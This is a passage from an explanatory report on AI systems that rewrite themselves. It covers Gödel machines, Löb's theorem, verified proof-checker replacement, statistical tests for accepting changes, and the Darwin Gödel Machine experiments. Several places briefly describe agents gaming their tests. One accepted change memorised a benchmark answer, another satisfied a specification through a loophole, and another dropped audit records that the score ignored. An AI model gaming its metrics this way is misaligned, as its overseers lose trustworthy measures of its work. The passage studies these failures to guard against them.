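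For the weaker models, repair was the main limit. With the general monitor calling them, Mistral and gemma raised the server task score only from 0.38 to 0.46 and 0.47. Their repairs could also do harm. The researchers put the repaired AppWorld programs back into their original surroundings, as might happen if an app's owner reversed a change. Of the 181 programs repaired by the three open models, 40 now did less than half as well there as before, compared with one of the 58 repaired by Codex.

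## Can a machine prove that a change to itself is safe?

A repair can pass its tests and still do damage in other situations, as some of the repaired AppWorld programs did when their old environment returned. A proof could in principle prevent this, because it covers every situation its assumptions allow, including ones nobody has thought of. A designer could therefore build a machine that changes its own code only after it proves that the change is an improvement.

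### The Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described it on paper. Its initial software has two parts that share the computer's time. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to all of the software, including itself. It starts from axioms, which are statements it uses without proof, about

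- the hardware, such as how each instruction changes the memory
- the initial software (this is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text)
- the environment, meaning whatever the designers know about how the world responds to the machine
- rewards and costs, for example that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1
- the utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximise.

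It also has the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. A typical utility function is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t*, *T* is the last step, and E is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. The machine changes itself as follows:

1. The searcher writes a candidate program, called switchprog, that can rewrite any of the software.
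2. It builds a proof line by line. Each new line must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, or record something the machine has observed in its own memory.
3. It checks whether the last line is the target theorem, which states that the rewrite is worth making.
4. If so, it changes a single bit, the switch bit, from 0 to 1 and hands control to switchprog.

The target theorem compares two versions of the same moment:

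*u*[*s*(*t*₁) with switch bit 1, *Env*(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) with switch bit 0, *Env*(*t*₁)]

*s*(*t*₁) is the state of the machine and *Env*(*t*₁) is the state of the environment at time *t*₁, which is slightly in the future because the check takes time. In words, running the rewrite at *t*₁ gives more expected utility than leaving the code as it is.

### Why the machine does not settle for a poor improvement

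"Leaving the code as it is" includes everything the unchanged code would later do, such as finding better rewrites. Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. Rewrite A would raise this to 12 points an hour but delete the proof searcher, so the machine would earn 12,000 points in total. If the machine waits instead, the searcher will find rewrite B after 100 hours, and B earns 15 points an hour. Waiting would then earn 100 × 10 + 900 × 15 = 14,500 points, so the target theorem for A is false. If A kept the searcher, adopting A first and B later would earn 100 × 12 + 900 × 15 = 14,700 points, and the theorem would be true.

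Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this. Any rewrite the machine carries out has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The comparison also covers future changes, because the value of switching depends on everything the new software will do, including any later rewrites of itself.

The proof takes one paragraph because the target theorem nearly contains the result. The proof assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they do not lead to a contradiction. In ordinary logic, anything can be proved from a contradiction, so a machine with inconsistent axioms could prove the target theorem even for a program that erases its memory. The result also depends on the initial searcher and the utility function. If the searcher would need a million years to find B, then A is the best rewrite available.

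The machine may even give up its ability to modify itself. If it can earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever forever, it may delete its proof searcher to press faster. Losing that ability is the second grade of failure, but here it would count as an improvement under the machine's utility function. The machine can also replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the old one. This protects the goal from careless edits even when the goal is bad, so Wiener's bottle factory could prove that each of its rewrites was useful and still bankrupt its owner.

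### Improvements without a proof

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore ignores some real improvements even if it has unlimited computing power. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs do not fit into its time and memory. Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, "humans cannot do much either", but people adopt most improvements without proof because they have worked in practice. A Gödel machine can also reason from experience, using its axioms about probability, but it must still prove that the evidence makes the change worthwhile.

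Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle, in Schmidhuber's view, because a machine meets only a limited number of events in its life.

Finding the proofs is the larger practical problem. The searcher tries many small proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time, according to a probability *P* fixed in advance. If one of these programs would produce the proof in *n* steps, the search takes roughly *n*/*P* steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal in its order of complexity because the factor 1/*P* does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, but the factor can still be enormous. If there are ten possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Each step of that program then requires about 10²⁰ steps of searching, which would take 3,200 years at a billion steps a second. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (Schmidhuber, 2006), he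 acknowledged that such methods did not yet lead directly to practical problem solvers, because the initial computation they require might be so large.

### Wrong axioms about the world

For unforeseen situations, the axioms about the environment matter more than either of these limits. Suppose the axioms of a warehouse robot imply that the floor is always dry. The robot proves that braking later would save time and rewrites itself to brake later. Then a pipe bursts, and the robot slides into a shelf. The proof is still valid, but the axioms were wrong about the floor. A proof about the radar program at Thule could likewise have been valid but based on axioms that described a world without a moon.

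The consequences can be worse than one bad rewrite, because the machine adds its observations to its proofs. Suppose the designers thought the water sensor could never read 1, and the axioms imply that it never does. If it one day reads 1, the observation contradicts the axioms. The machine can then prove the target theorem for any rewrite, so the proofs no longer protect against bad ones.

Schmidhuber notes that probabilities help avoid such contradictions. An axiom that gives a wet floor a one-in-a-million chance is still consistent after the floor gets wet. The designers don't have to list every event, since the axioms can allow for any environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate. But weaker assumptions imply less, so the machine can prove fewer rewrites useful.

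### Löb's theorem

Another difficulty arises when the new version will also act on proofs. To approve it, the old version needs grounds for accepting that what the new version proves will be true. It can't check each conclusion in advance, because many changes are meant to reach conclusions that the old version has not reached. A general rule that whatever the new version proves is true would avoid these checks, but if both versions have the same axioms, the rule lets the old version prove any statement, including false ones.

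The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If □*p* means "the axioms prove *p*" and → means "implies", the rule of trust is □*p* → *p*. Löb's theorem states that if a system proves □*p* → *p*, it also proves *p*. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses a famous conjecture to show how odd this is. The claim that the conjecture is true if it is provable seems harmless, but a system that could prove this claim could also prove the conjecture, even if the conjecture is false.

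The derivation uses three facts about systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If the system proves *A*, it also proves □*A*. It proves that □(*A* → *B*) and □*A* together imply □*B*. And it proves □*A* → □□*A*. Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves gives a sentence *L* that is equivalent to □*L* → *p*, or "if this sentence is provable, then *p*".

1. By construction, *L* → (□*L* → *p*).
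2. The system proves line 1, so by the first two facts it also proves □*L* → (□□*L* → □*p*).
3. By the third fact, □*L* → □□*L*. Together with line 2, this gives □*L* → □*p*.
4. Now add the rule of trust, □*p* → *p*. With line 3, it gives □*L* → *p*.
5. Line 4 is exactly what *L* states, so the system has proved *L*. By the first fact, it also proves □*L*.
6. Lines 4 and 5 give *p*.

The steps work for any *p*, including "0 = 1". A machine that accepts the rule of trust for every statement can therefore prove every statement, including the target theorem for any rewrite. So a machine with consistent axioms cannot prove the rule for every statement. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

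Many useful changes do not need the rule. Before switching to a faster sorting routine, for example, a machine can prove that the new routine always returns the same list as the old one. Problems arise when a change affects how the machine will reason later and the machine cannot work out the results in advance. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the machine cannot affirm that its present reasoning is sound, let alone its successor's.

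### Ways round the obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They studied agents that act only after proving that an action serves their goal. They wanted such an agent to be able to approve a successor of the same design, which could approve another, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. All the known ways to achieve this have drawbacks.

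One approach is to make each successor's axioms weaker. Let *T*₃ be a set of axioms that includes the rule "whatever *T*₂ proves is true". *T*₂ has the same rule for *T*₁, and *T*₁ has it for *T*₀. No system has this rule for itself, so Löb's theorem causes no contradiction. But each rewrite moves the machine down one level, so after three rewrites it cannot approve another successor in this way. Starting with *T*₁₀₀₀ raises the limit to a thousand rewrites, and each version can still prove less than the one before.

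A chain of trust that never ends causes a different problem, the procrastination paradox, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Suppose an agent has to press a button but can do it on any day. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version will act only on a proof that someone will press the button, and that whatever Tuesday's version proves is true. Monday's version therefore leaves the task to Tuesday's, which leaves it to Wednesday's for the same reason, and no version ever presses the button. A deadline would prevent this, because the last version would have no successor to rely on, but the chain would then be finite again.

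Designers can also restrict what the successor does. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests that the successor could prove theorems but take no actions. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean that the machine cannot rewrite some parts of its code. One commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, would prefer research that assumes a fixed top level, partly because it might then be easier to show that the AI has desirable properties. But the machine can then never correct mistakes in the parts it cannot change.

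Other researchers change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explains that Löb's theorem holds in any logic that meets certain conditions, even if □ stands for knowledge rather than proof. A logic that breaks one of these conditions can avoid the theorem, but it loses a form of reasoning that ordinary mathematics allows. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers replacing proofs with heuristic arguments, which change an estimate without settling the question. A system that works this way might be able to trust itself, because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to it. But nobody yet knew in enough detail how such a system would work, and its estimates could be wrong.

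The difficulty remains even when the length of proofs is limited, as it is on every real machine. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length.

### A theorem prover that replaces its own proof checker

In practice, a machine can often avoid the obstacle by proving something weaker than "whatever my successor proves is true". Milawa, a program that constructs and checks mathematical proofs, does this when it replaces its own proof checker. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how it works.

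Milawa's core is 1,700 lines of code, and about half of them check proofs. The original checker accepts only the most basic steps of logic, which makes it simple but also makes proofs extremely long. A command called switch replaces it with a new checker that a user has written. Before Milawa accepts the command, its current checker must have accepted a proof of the following statement, called the fidelity claim:

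For every *x* that the new checker accepts as a proof, the original checker accepts some proof *y* with the same conclusion.

The claim concerns which proofs exist and does not require the conclusions to be true, so Löb's theorem does not block it. For example, suppose a new checker can go from "*A* or *B*" to "*B* or *A*" in one step. The original checker has no such rule, but it can get there in three lines:

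1. *A* or *B* (given).
2. Not-*A* or *A* (a basic rule).
3. *B* or *A* (from lines 1 and 2, by another basic rule).

These lines work for any *A* and *B*, so the original checker could have reached every conclusion that the new step leads to.

Milawa goes through ten such replacements, from level 1 to level 11. A single jump was impractical because the proof would have been too large for the original checker. Even the proof for level 2 takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Each new level makes the next proof shorter. Davis and Myreen measured the effect on one example, a proof about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions. At level 1 they could not construct it even with 25 gigabytes of memory. Checking it took almost nine hours at level 2 and less than three minutes at level 11.

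All this shows only that the last checker is as reliable as the first. To show that the first is reliable, Davis and Myreen used a separate theorem prover, HOL4, whose logic is more powerful than Milawa's. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the core follows this logic, and that the software underneath runs the core correctly, down to the individual machine instructions. Together, these results imply that Milawa never accepts a false statement, whatever checkers its users install. During this work, Davis and Myreen found two small bugs that careful readers of the code had missed, but saw no way to use either to prove something false.

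Their conclusion still depends on several things outside the proof:

- HOL4 and the computer it ran on could contain errors.
- The proof uses a model of the processor that Davis and Myreen wrote and tested informally, and a real processor may behave differently.
- The operating system has to handle input and output correctly and keep other programs out of Milawa's memory.
- The definitions in the theorem may not express quite what Davis and Myreen intended.

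The theorem also allows Milawa to stop with an error message at any time, so even a program that always stopped immediately would satisfy it. Davis and Myreen ruled out this possibility for Milawa by running it through all its replacements, which took five days.

Milawa shows that a program can replace a central part of itself several times without losing the guarantee it started with. But people wrote all the new checkers and planned the proofs. The task is also unusually easy to specify, because a new checker only has to reach conclusions the old one could already reach. There is no such standard for a machine that must respond to a burst pipe.

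### What AI provers change

Milawa and the software under it took about four person-years to build and verify. AI systems could now do much of this work, since as of 2026 they can write long proofs of research-level mathematics that a computer can check. It is no longer true that AI systems cannot prove anything difficult without human help at the crucial points, an objection Schmidhuber had to answer in *Gödel Machines*.

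The prover does not have to be reliable, because a simple checker can reject any proof that contains a mistake. Davis and Myreen make this point about the large programs that already search for proofs, and it also applies to language models. An agent could have a language model write both a change and its proof, and install the change only if the checker accepts the proof. People would then have to trust the checker and the statement it checked, but not the model.

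Reducing the computation needed for proofs does not remove the limit that Löb's theorem places on what a system can prove, however good its search. It also cannot correct a false axiom about the floor of a warehouse.

Somebody also has to decide what to prove. For software this is often the hard part, unlike in mathematics, where the statement usually comes first and the work lies in proving it. Suppose an agent has to prove that its new login page never lets anyone in without the right password. A page that locks everybody out would satisfy this requirement. A more capable prover may make such cases more common, because it is better at finding loopholes like the one in Smith's factoring example. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the statement. A proof that a car recognises pedestrians, for example, would need a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels in a camera image.

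Cheap proofs are most useful where the old version can serve as the specification. Take the program that reads invoices and now needs a routine for French dates. An agent could prove that for every date in the old format, the new routine gives the same result as the old one:

for all *d* in the old format, new(*d*) = old(*d*)

Like Milawa's fidelity claim, this does not require a complete description of what the program is for. It rules out the main risk of letting the program rewrite itself, which was regressions on dates it could already read. But it would also preserve any mistakes in the old routine, and it does not settle whether 05/12/2026 is in May or December.

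A prover can also help people improve a specification. They could use it to check whether a login page that locks everybody out would meet the specification, and add a condition if it would. But they would have to think of this check, or have an AI suggest it, and then decide whether the result matters.

Schmidhuber has since worked on a version without proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues approximate the original design with coding agents that edit their own code. They use benchmark results to estimate which agents are worth developing further, and found that an agent's own score can be a misleading sign of how well it will improve itself.

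## How much testing does a change need when it cannot be proved safe?

Most self-modifying agents, including the coding agents of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, keep a change because it scored well on a test. Test scores depend partly on luck, so the more changes a machine tests, the more likely a useless one is to score well by chance.

### Why repeated testing misleads

Suppose a machine tests 100 changes that make no difference. It accepts a change only if chance alone would produce a result at least as good no more than 5% of the time. On average it accepts five. If the tests are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

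Choosing the version with the highest score also exaggerates the gain. Suppose 20 versions of an agent each have a 50% chance of solving any given task, and each is tested on 100 tasks. The highest score will be about 59 on average, but the version that earned it will still average 50 on 100 new tasks.

Many systems use a looser rule and keep any change that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models whose instructions another model kept editing. The rule used the same 40 problems for every edit, and a separate check used 120 fresh ones. When no large improvement was available, the rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of them brought no improvement on the fresh problems. The smallest model ended up 4.9 points worse.

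Reusing test questions makes this worse. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, describe an agent that answered questions from Wikipedia articles. The same 20 questions were used both to suggest changes and to judge them. The agent's score on those questions rose by as much as 24 points, but by the tenth round it scored 2 points lower on held-out questions than at the start. One accepted change stored the answer to a question about a Lady Gaga album. The agent then recalled this note for other questions containing the word "album" and left out articles it needed to answer them. On the held-out test, 13 answers got worse and none improved.

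### The cost of detecting a small improvement

To tell a success rate *p*₁ from a slightly higher rate *p*₂, each version needs roughly this many trials:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 50% to 52%, *n* is about 9,800. If a task takes five minutes, testing both versions takes 68 days on one machine.

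Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty no longer affect the comparison. Only the tasks on which the versions disagree show which is better. If they disagree on a share *d* of the tasks, the test requires about 7.85 · *d* / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² tasks. If only the new version succeeds on 6% of tasks and only the old one on 4%, the improvement is still 2 points, but about 2,000 tasks are enough, or 4,000 runs instead of 19,600. Using the same tasks doesn't reduce the number of runs if the versions succeed and fail independently, because they then disagree on half the tasks.

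A paired test needs at least six disagreements between the old and new versions to reach the 5% level. If all six favour the new version, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. With five, it is 6.3%. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had already solved 56 of 60 maths problems. The method being tested could only replace wrong answers, so it could correct at most four, too few to reach the 5% level.

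Large improvements take far fewer tests to detect. If a program fails on every French invoice, six correct readings by a new routine are enough to show that it handles them better. Checking that the routine has not damaged anything else takes longer. By the 3/*n* rule, testing 3,000 ordinary invoices without finding a new error rules out only a regression rate above about 0.1%.

### A fixed budget for errors

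Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof that the original Gödel machine required with a statistical test. They first published the idea in October 2025 and later revised it. In the revised version, the machine works as follows:

1. It proposes changes and tries them out on development data as often as it likes.
2. It picks one candidate and freezes it, together with the current version and the scoring rule.
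3. It sets aside part of a fixed error budget before it sees any results.
4. It compares the two versions on freshly drawn confirmation data. It installs the candidate only if the result passes at the level set aside.
5. It counts that part of the budget as spent, whether or not the candidate passed.

If the *k*th test has a probability of at most *α*ₖ of accepting a candidate that is no better, the probability of ever accepting such a candidate is at most *α*₁ + *α*₂ + … . This is true even if earlier results influence later candidates, as long as each test's bound holds given everything that came before. If the *α*ₖ add up to 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every change the machine accepts really improves the score.

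The 5% budget never runs out if its parts shrink fast enough. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a schedule that halves each time, starting at 2.5%, 1.25% and 0.625%. Wu and colleagues suggest 5% / [*k*(*k* + 1)] for the *k*th part, which shrinks more slowly later on. Neither schedule ever adds up to more than 5%. The table gives the number of paired tasks needed to detect the same 2-point improvement at each level, with disagreement on 10% of tasks. Only an improvement counts here, so the first level of 2.5% matches the earlier calculation.

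| Attempt | Level if the budget halves | Tasks needed | Level under 5% / [*k*(*k* + 1)] | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2,000 | 2.5% | 2,000 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 3,600 | 0.17% | 3,600 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5,600 | 0.045% | 4,300 |
| 20 | 0.000005% | 9,500 | 0.012% | 5,100 |

A machine that cannot run more tasks will reject more good changes. Wu and colleagues calculated how often a candidate that wins 55% of comparisons would be accepted, with at most 512 comparisons per attempt. Under the slower schedule, their test would accept it 24% of the time on the first attempt, 5% on the tenth and 1% on the fortieth. Even the best possible test would accept it only 62%, 15% and 4% of the time. They also proved that under such a cap the machine will almost certainly stop accepting changes eventually, although the proof gives no useful estimate of when.

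The procedure was demonstrated on a program that sorts photographs into 100 categories. The first candidate, trained further with smaller adjustments to its weights, was right where the old version was wrong in 3,941 of 25,000 comparisons, and the reverse happened in 954, so the machine installed it. The next candidate scored 0.4 points higher on development data, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the machine rejected it. On held-out photographs, that candidate scored only 0.04 points higher.

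The budget isn't always worth the extra evaluations. In one simulation, a program tuned its own settings for numerical calculations. When it accepted changes after a brief test, it accepted at least one bad change in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none in 2,000 runs but needed about nine times as many evaluations. Using a separate 5% test for each change also let no bad changes through, with slightly fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

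PACE uses a separate test of this kind, which can stop early. It starts with a balance of 1 and stakes half of it on each disagreement, so a win for the new version multiplies the balance by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the change is useless, these are fair bets at best, and the balance has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The machine accepts the change if the balance reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer mixed series. When ZayxShawn hid one real improvement among many doubtful edits, PACE accepted only that one. But the guarantee covers each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could still lead to five acceptances on average.

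### Tolerating a share of bad changes

Strict tests can reject most useful changes. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 288 candidate changes to a programming agent. About a third appeared in additional tests to meet their target for a worthwhile change, but their acceptance rule, based on 48 tasks, accepted only two. They also proved that, in the worst case, the number of runs needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the gap between the agent's score and a perfect score.

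TRUST, a method from Gao and colleagues, allows some errors. It limits the false evolution rate, the expected share of accepted changes that lower the true score by at least a chosen tolerance. In the main experiments, the limit was 30%, the tolerance was 10 points and each run had 30 rounds.

By default, each round uses 1% of error budget, and the test level is that 1% multiplied by one more than the number of changes accepted so far. The first change has to pass at the 1% level, which in betting terms means a balance of 100. After four acceptances, the level is 5% and a balance of 20 is enough. The test can become easier because one bad change among five accepted ones is a smaller share than one out of one. A language model can adjust how much a round uses, but only before the test, so the limit holds even if the model's judgement is poor.

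Gao and colleagues compared the rules using two language models on three benchmarks, two with questions about texts and one with programming problems. Each round used up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200, and they measured the results on 300 held-out tasks. The table shows averages across the six combinations of model and benchmark, each run five times.

| Rule | Gain in score (points) | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Improving candidates accepted | Worst fall during a run (points) |
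|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if the score rises | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.05 |

TRUST has only a small advantage in score over the simplest rule, which scored higher in two of the six combinations. The reduction in bad changes is much clearer. The starting agents had planted flaws, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title shown, so fixing these probably accounts for much of the gain. The Statistical Gödel Machine did badly partly because 40 tasks were far too few for the version of its test in the table. By the usual formula, the first candidate had to beat the current version by 32 points, and one tested in the last round had to beat it by 52.

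TRUST's formal guarantee is weaker than these results. A change that lowers the score by 9 points doesn't count as bad, and several such changes could follow one another. However, when the researchers tried a tolerance of zero, in just one combination, TRUST accepted no changes. The guarantee also assumes that TRUST corrects enough for reusing test tasks, but Gao and colleagues cannot calculate the right correction from the data.

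### When the possible designs have no limit

A machine can also change itself so that it fits almost any data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, describe a program that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree *d* can match any labels on *d* + 1 different numbers. If the program may raise the degree whenever this improves the fit, it can match 20 examples perfectly with degree 19, even if the labels are random. The perfect fit is then no reason to trust its answer for a new number.

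The VC dimension of a set of predictors is the size of the largest group of examples that the set can match however they are labeled. For polynomials up to degree *d*, it is *d* + 1. Let *G* be the set of all predictors the machine could reach by changing itself. By the theorem, the machine can be guaranteed to learn from enough examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if *G* has a finite VC dimension.

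If the dimension is at most *K*, then after *m* examples, with probability 1 − *δ*, the measured and true error rates differ by at most roughly √[(*K* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *m*] for every predictor in *G* at once. If the dimension is infinite, then for any *m*, *G* can label some set of 2*m* cases in every possible way. The *m* examples include at most half of these cases, and their labels are compatible with any labels for the rest, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every source of data.

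The limit must apply to all the designs the machine can reach, taken together. Even if each design gives fixed answers and so has no flexibility, a machine that can choose among an unlimited number of them may be able to match anything.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it meets two conditions. The new design must belong to a family with a fixed limit *K*, and its error on validation data must be lower than the old version's by at least 2*ε* + *τ*, where *ε* is the largest likely gap between measured and true error. The margin includes 2*ε* because the old version's measured error may be up to *ε* too high and the new version's up to *ε* too low. Each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least *τ*. If the error starts at 30%, cannot go below 10% and *τ* is 2 percentage points, the machine can accept at most ten changes. It can reuse the same validation data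 for all of them because *ε* applies to every design in the family.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a machine without such a limit will not necessarily fail. Large neural networks often do far better than these formulas predict. Real computers have finite memory, so *K* is always finite, but this doesn't help much. A one-megabyte program has about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, which shows only that *K* is at most 8 million, and a useful guarantee based on that bound would need many times 8 million examples.

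### Situations and harms outside the tests

These guarantees concern the average score on tasks like those in the test, and that average can rise while results in rare cases get worse. Suppose a change improves ordinary results by 2 points but causes a failure in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 2,000 tasks has an 18% chance of including that situation, and a single failure would barely affect the score. The machine would accept the change, which would be the correct decision by the test's standard. Wu and colleagues note that their result does not limit catastrophic losses. The test data may also not include situations that nobody foresaw.

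A change can also affect which tasks come afterwards. An agent that handles refunds faster might attract more refund requests, including fraudulent ones that the old version rarely saw. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and adds a correction for such effects. It does not prove that the guarantees still hold when a machine's own changes affect the data it is judged on.

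A test also does not detect harm that its score leaves out. An agent might work faster because it has stopped keeping records that an auditor will need next year. If the score measures only speed, a larger test will make the designers more confident that the change is an improvement. They can reject any change that leaves the records incomplete, but first somebody has to realise that the records matter.

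## How often do AI agents that rewrite their own code break themselves?

In the best-documented experiment, about half of the changes that AI agents made to their own code produced an agent that didn't work. A system can tolerate this failure rate because broken agents are easy to detect, so it can discard them and try again from a working version. Ten tasks are enough to show whether an agent still runs and can still edit code, while detecting a two-point drop in its score can take thousands.

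### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The experiment comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests on programming tasks. It starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for typing commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them completely. The agents call a language model whose weights never change. Each round has five steps:

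1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents. The choice is random, but it favours agents that score well and have few working children.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed, including the results of hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement in a copy of its own code. The result is the child.
4. The system tries the child on ten tasks and discards it if it does not run or can no longer edit code.
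5. A child that passes goes into the archive with its score, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system tests promising children on more tasks.

A parent's chance of selection is proportional to a weight *w*, which depends on its score *s* and its number of working children *n*:

*w* = 1 / [(1 + exp(5 − 10*s*)) · (1 + *n*)]

Among agents with no children, one that solves 50% of its tasks gets a selection weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% gets 0.047. Once the better agent has ten working children, its weight drops to 0.045, so the weaker agent becomes slightly more likely to be the next parent.

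SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in six programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. In May 2025, the SWE-bench score was about equal to that of the best open-source agent with confirmed results, though agents now score far higher. The SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

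Among other things, the agents learned to edit part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and to attempt a task several times and let a language model pick the best attempt. Some of these changes also helped with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the run, the initial agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. With the same model, the agent developed on Polyglot improved much less on that benchmark, from 35.6% to 36.8%.

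Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part changed. The Polyglot scores in the table come from 50 tasks, on which the initial agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the agent with the highest score | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

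The full system did best on both benchmarks, and the version without the archive made almost no progress. But most of these figures come from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### How many edits left a working agent

In October 2026 He published a reanalysis of the logs. It gives the following shares of attempts that left a working agent:

| Who made the edit | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
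|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 49% | 75% |
| The initial agent | 33% | 23% |

For SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues had counted almost the same, 51.3% and 32.5%.

The gap on SWE-bench widened during the runs. The share of working children rose from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second when agents edited themselves, but fell from 42% to 23% when the initial agent made every edit. Across both benchmarks, the initial agent's odds of producing a working child were lower by a factor of about 2.6 when the parent's score was 10 points higher. One possible reason is that the initial agent still had to overwrite whole files, while many of its descendants had better editing tools.

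Agents that edited themselves broke less often, but He found no sign that stronger parents made more useful changes. The advantage is also limited, because a system that starts with 43% of its edits working can produce at most 2.3 times as many working children.

Looking only at the survivors can be misleading. The system sometimes set a goal written by its designers, such as handling conversations that grew too long for the language model. With that goal, six children survived and completed at least 50 tasks, and all six had the problem less often than their parents. But getting those six took 34 attempts, a survival rate of 18%, compared with 40% for other edits. Counting every attempt, the goal made little difference to the chance of getting a working child that had the problem less often than its parent.

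### Whether edits fixed the failures that prompted them

An agent that still works after editing its own code may not perform better than it did before. On SWE-bench, a typical self-edit broke almost as many tasks as it fixed, and scores rose by an average of only 1.1 points per edit.

The logs also let us check whether the agents learned from their failures. For each edit, the system usually picked one task at random from those the parent had failed. If the edit responded to that failure, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. In 145 edits, the children solved the chosen task 12 times, compared with the 16.4 expected if the choice made no difference.

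The main test in He's paper is a bet like the one in PACE, starting with a balance of 1. A balance of 20 would have been good evidence that edits help more with the failures that prompted them than with other failures, but the balance fell to 0.15. A large effect is unlikely, since a simpler test would have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points about 89% of the time, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

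This does not prove the diagnoses were wrong. The system requested general improvements. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent change a range of lines instead of a whole file. Such a tool might help with all tasks equally, rather than favouring the one that prompted it.

### How selection can raise the score

The final SWE-bench agent was much better than the first, although the average edit helped very little. Selection can explain this. Suppose every edit either raises or lowers an agent's score by 6 points, with equal probability. An agent that scores 20% has four children, two at 26% and two at 14%. The average is still 20%, but the system is more likely to choose the 26% children as parents. Some of their children score 32%, and after five generations the best agent scores 50%.

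He simulated the runs using edits that had no effect on average but whose effects varied as much as those of the real edits seemed to. The best score was typically 51%, compared with 50% in the real run, and 90% of the simulated runs ended between 37% and 65%. When the initial agent made every edit, the simulation typically reached 44%, compared with 39% in the real run. Because the simulations used numbers from the same logs, they show only that selection could have produced the rise.

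The simulation also matched the run without an archive, at 24% against 23%, but this means little because the simulation assumed that edits in that run had no real effect. The run's low score is more informative. Each working child replaced its parent whether or not it scored better, so if the average edit had raised the score by more than about half a point, 80 rounds would probably have taken the agent well above 23%.

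### Edits to written instructions

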